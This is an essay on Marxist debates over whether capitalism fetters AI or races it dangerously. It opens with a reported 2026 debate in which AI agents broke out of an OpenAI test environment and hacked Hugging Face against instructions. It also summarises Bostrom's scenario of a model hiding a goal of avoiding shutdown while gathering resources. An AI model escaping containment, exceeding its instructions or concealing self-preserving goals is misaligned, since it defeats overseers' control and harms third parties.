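# The Marxist fettering thesis and the capitalist race in AI development

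## The two accounts and where they come from

Karl Marx used the word "fetters" for forms of ownership and work that hold back what a society could produce. Some writers on the left now apply the idea to automation and artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that capitalism produced these technologies but also keeps people from developing them fully or putting them to good use. Other writers on the left, who also start from Marx, have nearly the opposite worry, that competition for profit under capitalism drives AI companies to build faster than is safe.

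In September 2026, left-wing writers were also arguing about whether the dangers of AI were real, and that more prominent debate partly overshadowed this one.

### The quarrel over AI risk in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, prompted the debate by resigning from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his earlier employer, OpenAI, were racing towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at almost any intellectual task) and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that these concerns were not new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case in a 2014 book.

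But the setting had changed, and Leigh Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an article for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, described the incidents that preceded the resignation. AI agents from a swarm of roughly 1,200 had broken out of a closed test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, despite instructions to stay off the web. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also reached outside networks during tests. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety regime.

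Much of the left was unmoved. The British socialist Richard Seymour wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game, then gave his reasons at length in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He begins with Bostrom's view, which he rejects, that a machine can become very capable without acquiring good goals. On this view, training may leave the machine with a goal that nobody intended, such as avoiding being switched off, and it would then have reason to hide that goal and gather resources until it could act. Seymour replies that a language model is a fixed mathematical function that people run repeatedly, and that it has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. Researchers may speak of its "goals" because this helps them predict its output, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat these "goals" as real causes inside the machine that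 could produce further goals.

Seymour thinks the fear raised by the industry's warnings works as a reason to keep building, on the argument that unscrupulous developers will get there first if conscientious ones hold back. He does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying. He calls the result "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the firms that sell it. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of Seymour's article, also reports his view that the programs in the Hugging Face attack did what their makers had set them up to do, since OpenAI had connected the models to tools and loosened their restrictions to test them. He argues that baseless threats draw opposition and regulation away from employers who use the prospect of automation to press down wages, from the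 water and energy that data centres consume, and from fraud and sabotage.

Others made parts of the same case. Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?* observes that the companies disclosed their runaway tests just as they were courting stock-market investors, for whom "a rogue agent doubles as a press release". In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that there is no need to wait for a catastrophe because AI is already doing damage. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that the main danger to American jobs is the investment bubble that hype has inflated. Nine months earlier, Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) had discussed the link between hype and venture capital.

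Much of this rests on an older belief that language models string words together by probability without understanding them. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called such programs "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* traces how this view spread through left-wing magazines until many readers considered the question of AI's abilities settled. It counters that predicting the next word across an enormous range of text may force a system to build some internal model of the world. It adds that developers now also train models to work through problems step by step, which "autocomplete" describes poorly.

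Phillips accepts that the industry exaggerates, but argues that the danger is real, as the wolf was in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. He writes that many of those who want stronger precautions have nothing to sell. His examples are Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to the banking system's infrastructure, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government agency that now concentrates on cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. These examples support the claim that AI is seriously dangerous much more than the claim that it may kill everyone. Phillips does not suggest otherwise, and says that one can doubt extinction and still think the sceptics are too relaxed.

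The two men agree more than their headlines suggest. A company can profit from a true warning, so we can't judge the warning by the commercial motive Seymour describes. His argument about goals is stronger, but it applies only to disasters in which a system pursues its own ends. It does not change how we should judge the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI gave its models powerful tools and relaxed the controls, and another company suffered a break-in, that is a safety failure whether or not the models had goals of their own. The two men still disagree about large-scale loss of control, and no incident so far has settled that question.

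Both the view that capitalism is holding AI back and the view that capitalism is rushing it dangerously assume that AI is powerful or soon could be, though neither man dwells on this. Thoroughgoing sceptics reject that assumption. If AI only parrots its training data, there is little to hold back and the race is mostly a waste of money.

### Marx's terms, in a bakery

The rest of the subject needs five terms from Marx, and a bakery will do to illustrate all of them.

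The *forces of production* are the tools, machines, knowledge and human skill that a society can use to produce things. In the bakery, they are the ovens, the mixers, the recipes and the bakers' skill.

The *relations of production* are who owns and controls those forces, and on what terms people work with them. If one woman owns the bakery and pays the bakers by the hour, the relations are different than if the bakers own it together and share the takings, even though the ovens are the same. Under capitalism, private owners hire people for wages and produce for profit.

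*Capital* is money that someone invests to make more money. When a bakery owner buys flour to make loaves that sell for more than they cost her, the money she spends is capital, but the money a family spends on the same flour for its own bread is not.

*Profit* is what a baker has left after paying for flour, rent, wages and the wear on her ovens. Marx traced it to unpaid labour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003) explains his reasoning with a worker whose daily necessities take four hours of labour to produce and whose wage just covers them. If he works eight hours, he produces the value of his wage in the first four, and the value he adds in the other four, which Marx called "surplus value", goes to the owner. The encyclopedia also sets out serious objections, including the economist John Roemer's point that one could build a formally identical theory in which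 corn, not labour, creates the extra value. Neither account of AI depends on Marx's explanation of profit, since both can rest on the simpler claim that firms need profit to survive.

*Accumulation* is the reinvestment of profit to expand capital. Competition makes it a condition of survival for a firm, whatever its owner would prefer. For example, a bakery owner may put this year's profit into a faster oven partly out of ambition, but also because the bakery across the street has just installed one and can sell its bread for less. If she spent the money on a long holiday instead, she might lose her customers.

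### Two passages, one author

Marx summed up his theory of history in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). People enter into relations of production that suit the productive forces they have. For a time those relations help the forces grow, but later the two come into conflict: "From forms of development of the productive forces these relations turn into their fetters." An era of social revolution follows. Marx adds a condition that later readers have often found awkward, that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. On that view, anyone who announces the end of capitalism while it is still producing striking new technology needs to explain how the claim fits this condition.

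Marx's model was the end of feudalism, which he and Engels had recounted eleven years earlier in *Manifesto of the Communist Party*. In their account, closed guilds controlled industrial production under feudalism but could no longer meet demand as markets grew. Manufacturers who divided labour inside a single workshop replaced the guild-masters, and steam and large-scale industry later replaced those manufacturers.

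The other account comes from the same chapter. Marx and Engels write that "the bourgeoisie cannot exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production", where the bourgeoisie is the class that owns capital. Earlier ruling classes in industry had survived by keeping their methods unchanged. Marx and Engels admire what the bourgeoisie had produced in barely a century, including railways, steam navigation and the electric telegraph. Shortly afterwards, they express alarm, comparing bourgeois society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers his spells have called up.

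Marx and Engels use the sorcerer to describe an economic danger, though a reader who knows the AI debate may take him for a prophecy about runaway machines. In a commercial crisis, they write, factories stand idle and goods go to waste because society has produced more than it can sell, and the productive forces have become "too powerful" for the property relations that fetter them. The compulsion to innovate, the loss of control and the fetters all appear within a few pages of each other, so Marx's readers can come away with either account of AI.

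The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose reconstruction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, thought one theory could include both ideas. On his reading, capitalism exists because it develops the forces of production, and it will give way once it stops doing so. The two passages then describe successive stages, with capitalism first spurring technology and later fettering it. The encyclopedia calls the historical evidence for the general theory patchy, since some societies stagnated for long periods without any revolution. The sequence also does not help much with AI, because people make both complaints about the same companies in the same years.

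According to the encyclopedia, Marx objected to capitalism's social arrangements but admired its technical achievements. Both accounts of AI follow him in this, and neither treats the technology as bad in itself.

### The two accounts in brief

According to the fettering account, capitalism has created machines that could free people from a great deal of work, but firms develop and use them only where doing so is profitable. Some technology therefore comes late or never, and much of the rest serves narrow ends. Under other relations of production, society could automate more and share the benefit. The best-known holders of this view are Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, who set it out in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2013). Their position, called left accelerationism, is that the left should take over and extend the technology that capitalism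 has built rather than resist it. Fred Turner, a Stanford scholar who has reviewed their work, found this position unexpected from critics of consumer capitalism.

On the race account, each AI company expects its rivals to press ahead, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making anyone safer. All of them therefore speed up or cut precautions, even those whose own staff fear the result. The pressure comes from competition and the need for profit, so replacing one chief executive with a more careful one would not remove it. Its main advocate on the left is the journalist Garrison Lovely, who wrote Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) and then a book, *Obsolete*. According to Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he traces AI's present harms and possible catastrophes to the same causes, chiefly competitive pressure and concentrated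 power.

The two camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. Williams and Srnicek say in their manifesto that competition between firms spurs technological development, and that capitalism has released technology as well as suppressing it.

The companies at issue are the *frontier labs*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models. *Safety* here means preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control. An accident could be a badly configured test that gives a model access to the open internet. Misuse could be a criminal using a model for fraud or sabotage. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system they have built. Low wages, polluted air and invasive surveillance may be just as serious, and several of the writers above think them more urgent, but they are not the main work of the labs' safety teams, and a company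 could do badly on all of them while doing well on safety in this sense.

It matters in practice which account is right, because the fettering account suggests removing restraints on AI while the race account suggests adding them. Someone who holds the race account has reason to welcome the Sanders–Casar bill, since a law that binds every American lab lets each of them slow down without falling behind the others. Someone who holds the fettering account has to ask whether the bill's permanent ban on the most powerful AI would be another fetter. Williams and Srnicek want to free technology from the demands of profit, which is different from freeing companies from safety rules. But a government that heard only that capitalism is holding this technology back could easily start by removing those rules.

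## What it means for an economic system to hold technology back

Whether capitalism holds AI back depends partly on what counts as holding it back. An economy might stop improving its technology, or improve it more slowly than it could, or improve it quickly and then waste it. Marx's word "fetters" could mean any of these, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

G. A. Cohen drew many of the distinctions between meanings of "fettering" in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) and later in a chapter of *History, Labour and Freedom* (1988). The philosopher Joshua Cohen summarises and criticises that chapter in *Minimalist Historical Materialism*. According to Joshua Cohen, G. A. Cohen wanted a meaning that made it believable both that class-divided societies eventually fetter their productive forces and that a revolution in the relations of production follows when they do.

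In an essay reprinted in the economist John Roemer's *Analytical Marxism* (1986), G. A. Cohen measures productive power by how little labour a society must spend to meet its workers' inescapable physical needs. Suppose a day's necessities take four hours of work, and better ploughs and ovens bring that down to two. Productive power has then grown, whether people spend the two spare hours making more goods, resting or looking unsuccessfully for work. Cohen adds that knowledge is the part of the productive forces with the most room to grow, so in later periods their growth is largely the growth of useful science.

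### Absolute stagnation

On the strictest reading, relations of production fetter the productive forces only when they stop them growing altogether. The evidence would be a long period in which necessities took the same amount of labour to produce and nobody adopted better methods. There would also need to be some reason to attribute this to the relations of production, since a plague or a fuel shortage could have the same effect. A steady run of useful inventions would refute the claim of fettering.

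G. A. Cohen rejected the reading that fettering means a complete halt in technological development. As Joshua Cohen explains, such a halt is not especially likely even in a rigid class society, so on this reading Marx's theory would depend on something that might never happen.

Capitalism is a particularly poor candidate for a system that holds technology back. Ellen Meiksins Wood, in the London Review of Books' *Why Not Socialism?*, argues that technology has tended to improve a little in most periods, but that only capitalism makes constant improvement a condition of survival. The historian Robert Brenner makes a related argument in Roemer's collection. In most farming societies before capitalism, he writes, peasants had their own access to land and tools and could feed themselves without selling anything, so they were under little pressure to specialise or cut costs. Brenner thinks these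 property relations kept modern economic growth from appearing, but he does not claim that nothing ever improved.

Capitalism has produced today's AI, so it has not stopped developing the productive forces. Anyone who says that capitalism fetters AI must therefore mean something weaker than a complete halt.

### Relative slowness

The weaker claim is that the productive forces grow more slowly than they would under other relations of production. Capitalism could double productive power every ten years and still fetter it in this sense, if another system would have doubled it every eight. This claim is much easier to believe, since few systems develop the productive forces so fast that no other system could do it faster.

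Fettering is hard to prove because growth that never happened leaves no record. A researcher could compare two countries that began with similar technology and different forms of ownership, or follow one industry through a change of ownership. Either way, she would have to allow for differences in schooling, trade and war. Evidence from a single system is weaker. A company that buys a patent to suppress it holds back that invention, but a public ministry might also suppress inventions for its own reasons.

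The sociologist Erik Olin Wright raised a broader doubt in a 2011 lecture outline, *Critiques & reconstructions of classical historical materialism*. He lists the criticism that Marx's theory gives no general reason why class relations must end up fettering the productive forces, though there may be a good argument that one particular kind does. Anyone who claims that capitalism fetters them therefore has to argue from how capitalism works, rather than from a general pattern of history.

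Slowness is also an unlikely cause of revolution. People would have to know about the growth they were missing and care enough about it to risk their jobs or lives. Few would take that risk just because an economy was growing at 2 per cent a year when it could have grown at 3.

### Use fettering and net fettering

Wright lists a reply to his own criticism, which is to look at how productive power is used instead of how it grows. Use fettering occurs when a society leaves productive power it already has idle, or puts it to worse ends than another system would. For example, a bakery with good ovens and skilled bakers might sit idle all afternoon while people in the next street go without bread because they can't pay for it.

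Marx's own texts allow for this reading. The 1859 preface is about relations that used to help the productive forces develop, but the *Manifesto* describes commercial crises that periodically destroy existing productive forces. Part of the difficulty is the word "develop". Robert Ware notes in *Fettered Forces and New Found Freedom* (2019) that G. A. Cohen found it ambiguous, in German as well as English, between improving something and making it actual. For example, a technique that works only in the laboratory has been improved but not made actual.

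Idle productive power is fairly easy to find. Evidence could include surveys of factory capacity, stocks of unsold food, figures for unemployed engineers, and machines that firms leave unused because hiring people is cheaper. But every economic system leaves some productive power idle, if only because equipment needs maintenance, so a critic still has to show that another system would leave less idle.

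Showing that an economic system uses technology badly is harder, because it requires an argument about which ends are better. G. A. Cohen's complaint that capitalism favours more output over more leisure depends on such an argument. Crooked Timber's *G.A. Cohen on the output bias* (2024) discusses this complaint.

Critics who argue that capitalism keeps the productive forces from being used well can still concede much about how well it develops them. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) grants that capitalism has developed these forces exceptionally well and maintains that workers could put them to far better use. Ware thinks socialists should never have promised to out-produce capitalism, and that the promise has damaged socialist practice. He would base the case for socialism on how people working in association would use the means of production and their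 free time.

Use alone is not a sufficient test, because a village can keep its only oven going day and night and still have very little bread. Net fettering therefore combines growth and use. A system fetters if another would put more productive power to effective use over time. As Joshua Cohen reports it, G. A. Cohen's proposal is a combined test of this sort, under which a system fetters if its output follows a lower path over the years than another system could achieve. Applying the test requires figures for both growth and use over a period of years.

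### An example with numbers

Suppose two systems, A and B, started level a generation ago. The units are arbitrary.

| | Productive power | Share used well | Power used well |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | one half | 50 |
| System B | 80 | nine tenths | 72 |

A is not development-fettered compared with B, because it has built up more productive power in the same time, 100 units to B's 80. It is use-fettered, because it uses half of its power well while B uses nine tenths. It is also net-fettered, because it ends up with 50 units used well and B ends up with 72. Defenders and critics of A can therefore both cite correct figures, the 100 units it has built up and the 50 it uses well.

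A system can also be use-fettered without being net-fettered. If B used only six tenths of its 80 units well, its total would be 48. A would still be more wasteful than B, but its total would be slightly higher.

The figures above are for a single year, but net fettering is about what happens over time. If A's productive power in the table grows by 5 per cent a year and B's by 2 per cent, while the shares used well stay the same, A catches up after thirteen years, with about 94 units used well against B's 93. A's running total passes B's in the twenty-fourth year. A therefore looks net-fettered over ten years but not over fifty. Joshua Cohen mentions the related problem of how heavily to discount later improvements, but sets it aside. That is hard to do for AI, because many of its promised benefits lie in the future.

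### Compared with what?

Absolute stagnation is the only reading of fettering that can be judged by looking at one system alone. Every other reading requires comparing the system with an alternative, so the claim that "capitalism fetters AI" is incomplete until someone names the alternative. Capitalism could hold AI back compared with one alternative but not with another.

Whether capitalism fetters AI may well depend on the alternative it is compared with. The many possible alternatives include a public laboratory that answers to a parliament and gives its models away, a federation of worker-owned firms, a centrally planned economy, and the present companies under much stricter law (which would still be capitalism). The public laboratory might spread the benefits of AI more widely than today's companies do, while a planned economy might never have paid for the computers. Capitalism would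 then fetter AI compared with the public laboratory but not compared with the planned economy.

The alternative also has to be a whole system, because the arrangements that make A grow may also make it wasteful. A critic who combines A's 100 units with B's nine tenths, and complains that A is falling short of the 90 it could have, has to describe relations of production that would deliver both. For example, a patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for some years, and the prospect of that monopoly is one reason people invest in inventing. If a government abolished patents, people could use existing inventions more freely, but there might be fewer new ones.

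The alternatives to capitalism also have to be possible. Jacobin reports that G. A. Cohen saw the collapse of the Soviet Union as confirming Marx's theory, because in that theory the level of the productive forces limits which forms of society can exist at a given time. The same limit applies to alternatives people imagine today. We learn little about whether capitalism is holding AI back now by comparing it with a society that would use AI superbly but could only exist once AI had already made everything cheap.

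### Measured how, and for whom?

The example assumed that somebody had already worked out how much power each system was using well. Joshua Cohen's main objection is that nobody has said how to do this.

G. A. Cohen saw that gross national product might be the wrong measure and suggested that the theory might need a richer idea of the standard of living. In his view, a socialist who suspects that capitalism is better at growth can still reasonably prefer socialism for the way it uses productive power, but only by giving up national product as the measure. Joshua Cohen admits that G. A. Cohen neither quite endorses nor rejects the standard-of-living test, and attributes it to him partly because the theory would be even less clear without it.

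He then asks what result the test would give in ordinary cases, such as when people work longer hours for more pay. Asking them whether their standard of living has gone up won't settle the question, because Marx's theory doesn't treat people's preferences as decisive.

Distribution makes it harder to judge whether a system holds technology back. Suppose A and B each have ten people, and each unit of power a system uses well produces one unit of goods. In A everyone gets 5. In B one person gets 45 and the other nine get 3 each. B has the higher total, 72 against 50, and the higher average, but nine out of ten people are worse off in B than in A. A is fettered if the standard is total goods, but B falls short if the standard is the position of the worst-off.

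Joshua Cohen thinks the theory has problems whichever measure of the standard of living it uses. If it requires only that nobody could gain without someone else losing, so many arrangements qualify that the theory gives little indication of which to expect. If it uses the total, he finds it implausible that societies survive or fail on that basis, and he adds that it might not be good news if they did. He also doubts the reply that the great changes of the past, such as the rise of capitalism, were improvements on every sensible measure. And if the standard of living includes freedom and dignity, the theory becomes a general belief in human progress that has little to do with technology.

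The objection is strong against a theory that claims to explain all of history, but weaker against a claim about one technology, because a critic of AI companies can choose a measure and defend it. She might say that a society uses AI well when AI shortens the working week for low-paid workers, and compare systems on that basis. Others could then dispute the measure she has stated.

### Fettering without revolution

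In his preface, Marx claims that relations of production become fetters and predicts that social revolution follows. He could be right about the fetters even if no revolution follows.

Some societies stagnated for long periods without a revolution. Brenner explains this by arguing that before capitalism, individuals and classes generally had good reason to keep their existing property relations, even though those relations prevented growth. He thinks capitalism emerged as an unintended result of their conflicts.

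In the essay that Roemer reprinted, G. A. Cohen describes a "transitional case" in which the relations of production already fetter the productive forces but survive for a while because the ruling class still has the power to keep them. He expects Rockefeller, for example, to oppose socialism because nobody would be as rich as Rockefeller under it.

G. A. Cohen could not explain how the delay ends. He compares Marx's theory with the statement that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. That was reasonable to believe before Darwin, but Darwin showed how such a feature could come about, and Cohen concedes that nobody has done the same for Marx. He admits that he has no good answer to what moves the new class to act or what ensures that it wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, borrowing Darwin's answer would not help much. People might try new economic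 arrangements and keep the productive ones, but the outcome would then depend heavily on chance, and Marx wanted to predict communism.

Workers may also have sound reasons not to revolt. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argues in the same collection that the move to socialism could leave workers so much worse off at first that they would do better to accept a compromise, even if socialism would eventually benefit them. Under that compromise, owners keep part of their profits and agree to invest another part in ways that raise workers' living standards. Jon Elster, another contributor, says a successful socialist revolution needs a class able to carry it out and productive forces advanced enough for socialism to develop them better than capitalism would. He doubts that one country typically has both at once.

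In *Fettering, development and revolution*, Alan Carter (1998) examines several meanings of fettering, including development, use and net fettering, and concludes that none of them supports the Marxist theory of revolution. He argues that they are all consistent with a rival anarchist theory of how one era gives way to another. If he is right, even clear proof that capitalism fetters technology would not support Marx's theory of revolution.

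Each reading has difficulty explaining how fettering would bring capitalism down. A complete halt might well provoke a revolt, but it may never come, and slow growth is common but hard to notice. Use fettering looks more promising, because unemployed people can see an idle factory for themselves. But capitalism has wasted productive power since at least the crises that Marx and Engels described in 1848, so anyone who thinks waste is enough to bring it down needs to explain why it has lasted so long. Net fettering depends on a calculation that economists would struggle to make, and people seem unlikely to revolt over it.

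Finn Bowring defends the looser readings. He accepts that fettering had a specific meaning for Marx, but sees good reasons to use the idea more flexibly, as long as people do so with care. He draws on relative fettering and use fettering to extend the idea beyond a narrow concern with production, so that critics can apply it to the social and environmental irrationality of modern capitalism. This is compatible with Carter's view, because Carter asks whether fettering explains revolutions, while Bowring wants to use it to criticise existing society, and it could be useful for that even if no revolution ever came.

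Wright's outline suggests a similar retreat. He notes that fettering does not guarantee that anyone will be able to change the relations of production, and one response is to treat Marx's theory as an account of what is possible rather than a forecast. Left accelerationists can accept this, since their programme depends on the diagnosis being true but not on the forecast.

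## How capitalism could restrain automation

Capitalist firms may leave useful machines unbuilt or unused for several reasons. The one Marx stressed was cheap labour.

### When people cost less than machines

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx starts from the fact that building a machine takes labour. If people only wanted to produce goods with less labour, they would use every machine that took less labour to build than it replaced. A capitalist uses a machine only if it costs less than the wages it would save him. This test is stricter because, on Marx's theory, he pays his workers for only part of the labour they do.

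Suppose a machine takes 700 hours of labour to build and replaces 1,000 hours of work by hand over its lifetime. Society would save 300 hours by using it. Suppose also that an hour of labour adds £20 to a product's value, and that the worker gets £10 of this in wages. On Marx's theory, the machine sells for the value of all the labour in it, which is £14,000. The workers it would replace cost the firm £10,000. Buying the machine would lose the firm £4,000, so it keeps the workers. It would buy the machine if wages rose above £14 an hour.

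Marx makes a similar point by imagining a machine that costs £3,000, which is also a year's wages for the 150 men it displaces. If those men spend half their time working for their own wages and half for their employer, they add £6,000 of value in the year. The machine then contains only half as much labour as it replaces, but the employer saves nothing by switching to it.

Marx also gave real examples. Americans had invented a stone-breaking machine, but the English did not use it because stone-breakers earned so little that the machine would have raised costs. Women still sometimes hauled canal boats in England instead of horses, because keeping women whom nobody else would employ cost almost nothing. English inventors designed machines that only North Americans used. He thought England, "the land of machinery", wasted human labour more shamefully than anywhere else.

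In two of Marx's cases, employers adopted machines after the law restricted whom they could employ or for how long. Mine owners employed women and young children underground until Parliament banned it, and only then turned to machinery. In some branches of the woollen industry, the Factory Acts limited children's hours, so employers needed two sets of children to cover a day. Parents would not accept less pay for the shorter shift, so employers brought in machines instead. A factory inspectors' report of 1858, which Marx quotes, describes a "piecing machine" that let one older child do the work of four or six half-timers, and credits the half-time system with stimulating its invention. The price of labour can therefore affect which machines people invent, as well as which ones they use. These cases also show that legal restrictions on owners can speed up automation.

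Marx concludes more broadly in a footnote that a communistic society would have "a very different scope for the employment of machinery". He does not describe that society there or explain how it would get its machines. Non-socialists also made the observation about wages. Marx quotes the economist David Ricardo, who had written that employers often cannot use machinery until wages rise.

### Without the labour theory of value

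The example assumed that a machine's price depends on the labour in it, an assumption many economists reject. John Roemer showed in *Analytical Foundations of Marxian Economic Theory* (1981) that the central point holds without it. He calls a new technique *viable* if it lowers a firm's costs at current prices, and *progressive* if it reduces the total labour needed to produce goods, including the labour that goes into machines and materials. A firm will adopt a viable technique, but a progressive technique may not be viable.

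A simplified version shows where the gap comes from. Say a machine takes M hours to build and replaces D hours of work. Its builders earn b pounds an hour, and the workers it would replace earn d pounds. The machine's makers and their suppliers add a profit of m, expressed as a fraction of the wages they pay. Using the machine saves labour whenever M is less than D. The firm buys it only if

(1 + m) × b × M < d × D

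If nobody took a profit and everyone earned the same wage, these two tests would be identical. In the example above, m is 1, because the machine sells for twice what its builders earned. The firm therefore compares the cost of 1,400 hours at the going wage with the cost of 1,000.

The gap arises partly because the price of a machine includes the seller's profit, while the wages a firm pays its own workers do not. With equal wages and a more modest markup of 20 per cent, a firm will buy a machine that replaces 1,000 hours of labour if it took less than about 833 hours to build. Firms won't buy machines that take between 833 and 1,000 hours, but these would have saved relatively little labour. A machine that takes 100 hours to build is still well worth buying. Profit alone should therefore hold back marginal improvements far more than transformative ones.

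Unequal wages can make the gap much wider. If a stone-breaker earns a third of what a toolmaker earns, and the markup is the same, the machine is worth buying only if it takes less than about 278 hours to build. Marx's most shocking examples are of this kind, and they suggest that AI would spread slowly into badly paid work even if it could do that work well.

Roemer proves that if everyone earns the same wage and the rate of profit is positive, any machinery that saves a firm money by replacing labour also saves labour overall. But some machinery that would save labour would not save money, so firms pass it up. If wages differ, firms can also adopt machinery that saves no labour. For example, software could be a cheap way to replace a few lawyers even if badly paid people spend so many hours preparing it that no labour is saved overall.

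Some of the gap would remain in any economy. Building a machine takes labour now, and the savings arrive over several years, during which the machine may break or a better one may appear. Planners in a planned economy would also require some return for the wait and the risk, so they would reject some machines that were expected to save more hours of labour than they took to build. The wage limit is evidence of fettering only to the extent that profits exceed this return, or that wages are low because workers have no better choice.

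### Patents, secrecy and monopoly

A firm may also hold a technology back by controlling who can use it. Patents give it that control for a limited time. Secrecy can last longer, since a patent holder has to publish the invention. A firm that controls something everybody else needs, such as a particular chip, may not require patents or secrecy.

Suppose a company owns a program that costs it £1 each time someone uses it. Forty customers would pay up to £10 for a use, and another sixty would pay up to £3. If the company charges £3, it sells to all hundred and makes a £200 profit. If it charges £10, it sells to only forty but makes £360, so it chooses the higher price. This is use fettering, because the program already exists and works, but sixty people go without it even though they value it at more than it costs to provide.

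But if the program cost £300 to develop, a company that expected to charge £3 would never have built it. A public laboratory could pay the £300 out of taxes and charge £1, and everybody would use the program. Counting the development cost, society would gain £180 from the public laboratory, compared with £60 from the private monopoly. The public laboratory is better on these figures, provided that it would have thought of the program and kept the cost to £300, a condition that critics of patents often leave out.

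Secrecy also wastes effort, because firms may pay to solve problems that a competitor has already solved. Monopoly can slow the next invention. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product than a newcomer does, because the product partly replaces the monopolist's existing sales.

Srnicek and Williams use this argument in the "Accelerate" manifesto, which Critical Legal Thinking published in 2013, when Apple and Samsung were suing each other over smartphone patents. They cite "patent wars and idea monopolisation" as signs that capital needs to escape competition and that its approach to technology has become "increasingly retrograde". Patent wars cost money, but they don't show that technology as a whole would have advanced faster without patents, because Apple and Samsung were also spending heavily on new products.

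### Effort goes to what sells

Even a firm with no monopoly decides what to develop based on who will pay. A team of programmers could build either a tool that helps retailers target advertisements or one that helps rural clinics spot infections early. If retailers would pay £2 million and the clinics can afford £100,000, the team builds the advertising tool, even if the clinics' patients would gain more. The clinics' tool would also benefit people who would otherwise catch infections from those patients, but they would pay nothing for it.

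Owners also have little financial reason to use automation to give workers more leisure. If a new machine halves the work in a bakery, the owner can sell twice as much bread or send everyone home at lunchtime, but only selling more bread brings in more money. Srnicek and Williams note that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day, but they complain that technology has instead let work spread into the rest of life.

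The manifesto claims, in its main sentence on fettering, that capitalism "has begun to constrain the productive forces of technology", or at least to "direct them towards needlessly narrow ends". The second, weaker claim is much easier to defend. In support of the first, Srnicek and Williams wrote that nothing was developing except slightly better consumer gadgets, in a world that might have had space travel. That description no longer holds, because private companies have since built AI systems that write software and prove theorems, which are far more than improved consumer gadgets.

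The complaint about narrow ends still holds, because it does not depend on the technology being dull. But the preference for space travel in the manifesto shows how much people can disagree about which ends are better. Governments paid for the space programmes of the 1960s, and many taxpayers would rather have had the money spent on housing.

### The manifesto and the demand for full automation

In their manifesto, Srnicek and Williams argue that capitalism restrains technology and that the left should "unleash latent productive forces" by repurposing existing infrastructure. They wager that much existing research has transformative potential that is still unexploited, and they urge the left to revive the old argument that capitalism holds back progress as well as being unjust. They also distinguish acceleration from mere speed.

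"Wager" is a fair word for the claim about hidden potential, because such potential is hard to test for. Anyone who could say exactly what a technology might do under another system would already have done much of the work of developing it. *A Marxist heresy*, a review essay in Radical Philosophy, traces this part of the accelerationist manifesto to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, which describes relations of production that turn into fetters. Earlier accelerationists had drawn more on the restless capitalism described in the *Communist Manifesto*. The reviewer thinks that "repurposing" is now the key term and that "acceleration" adds little to it.

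Srnicek and Williams turned the argument into a political programme in *Inventing the Future* (2015). Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch recalls in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* that the book's cover called for full automation and a universal basic income. The book also called for a shorter working week and a weaker work ethic.

They make automation a political demand because they do not expect firms to pursue it on their own. By their account, fewer than one in ten of the American companies that could have benefited from industrial robots had installed any. They cite estimates that machines could take over between 47 and 80 per cent of existing jobs, and treat these as the most a political project could achieve rather than as a forecast. To increase automation, they propose more public investment, higher minimum wages and more research into machines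 that replace workers instead of assisting them.

The higher minimum wage follows from Marx's argument, since more expensive labour makes more machines worth buying. A basic income would work similarly. People who can live without a job can refuse the worst ones, so employers have to raise the pay or use machines instead. A basic income would also support people whose jobs disappear. Without that support, a demand for full automation would be hard to propose to a trade union.

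These remedies raise a problem for the claim that capitalism itself restrains automation, because a capitalist government can raise the minimum wage and pay for research. Srnicek and Williams concede that their demands "will not break us out of capitalism". If such measures would free automation, what restrains it is a low-wage, low-investment version of capitalism. A reader could accept everything they write about robots and conclude that the country needed better labour policy.

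### Benanav's objection

In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the economic historian Aaron Benanav agrees with writers like Srnicek and Williams that there are too few good jobs, but he denies that rapid automation is the cause. If it were, output per worker should have been growing unusually fast, but in the rich countries its growth had slowed. He blames slow economic growth instead. Since the 1970s, he argues, manufacturers worldwide have built more capacity than they can profitably use, which discourages investment, and no other industry has replaced manufacturing as a source of rapid growth.

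If, for example, factories increase their output by 5 per cent a year and output per worker grows by 4 per cent, they need about 1 per cent more workers each year. If output growth then falls to 1 per cent and productivity growth falls to 2 per cent, they need about 1 per cent fewer. Jobs disappear even though technology is improving half as fast as before. Someone who looked only at the factory floor would see machines replacing people in both periods, and might well blame the machines for the job losses in the second.

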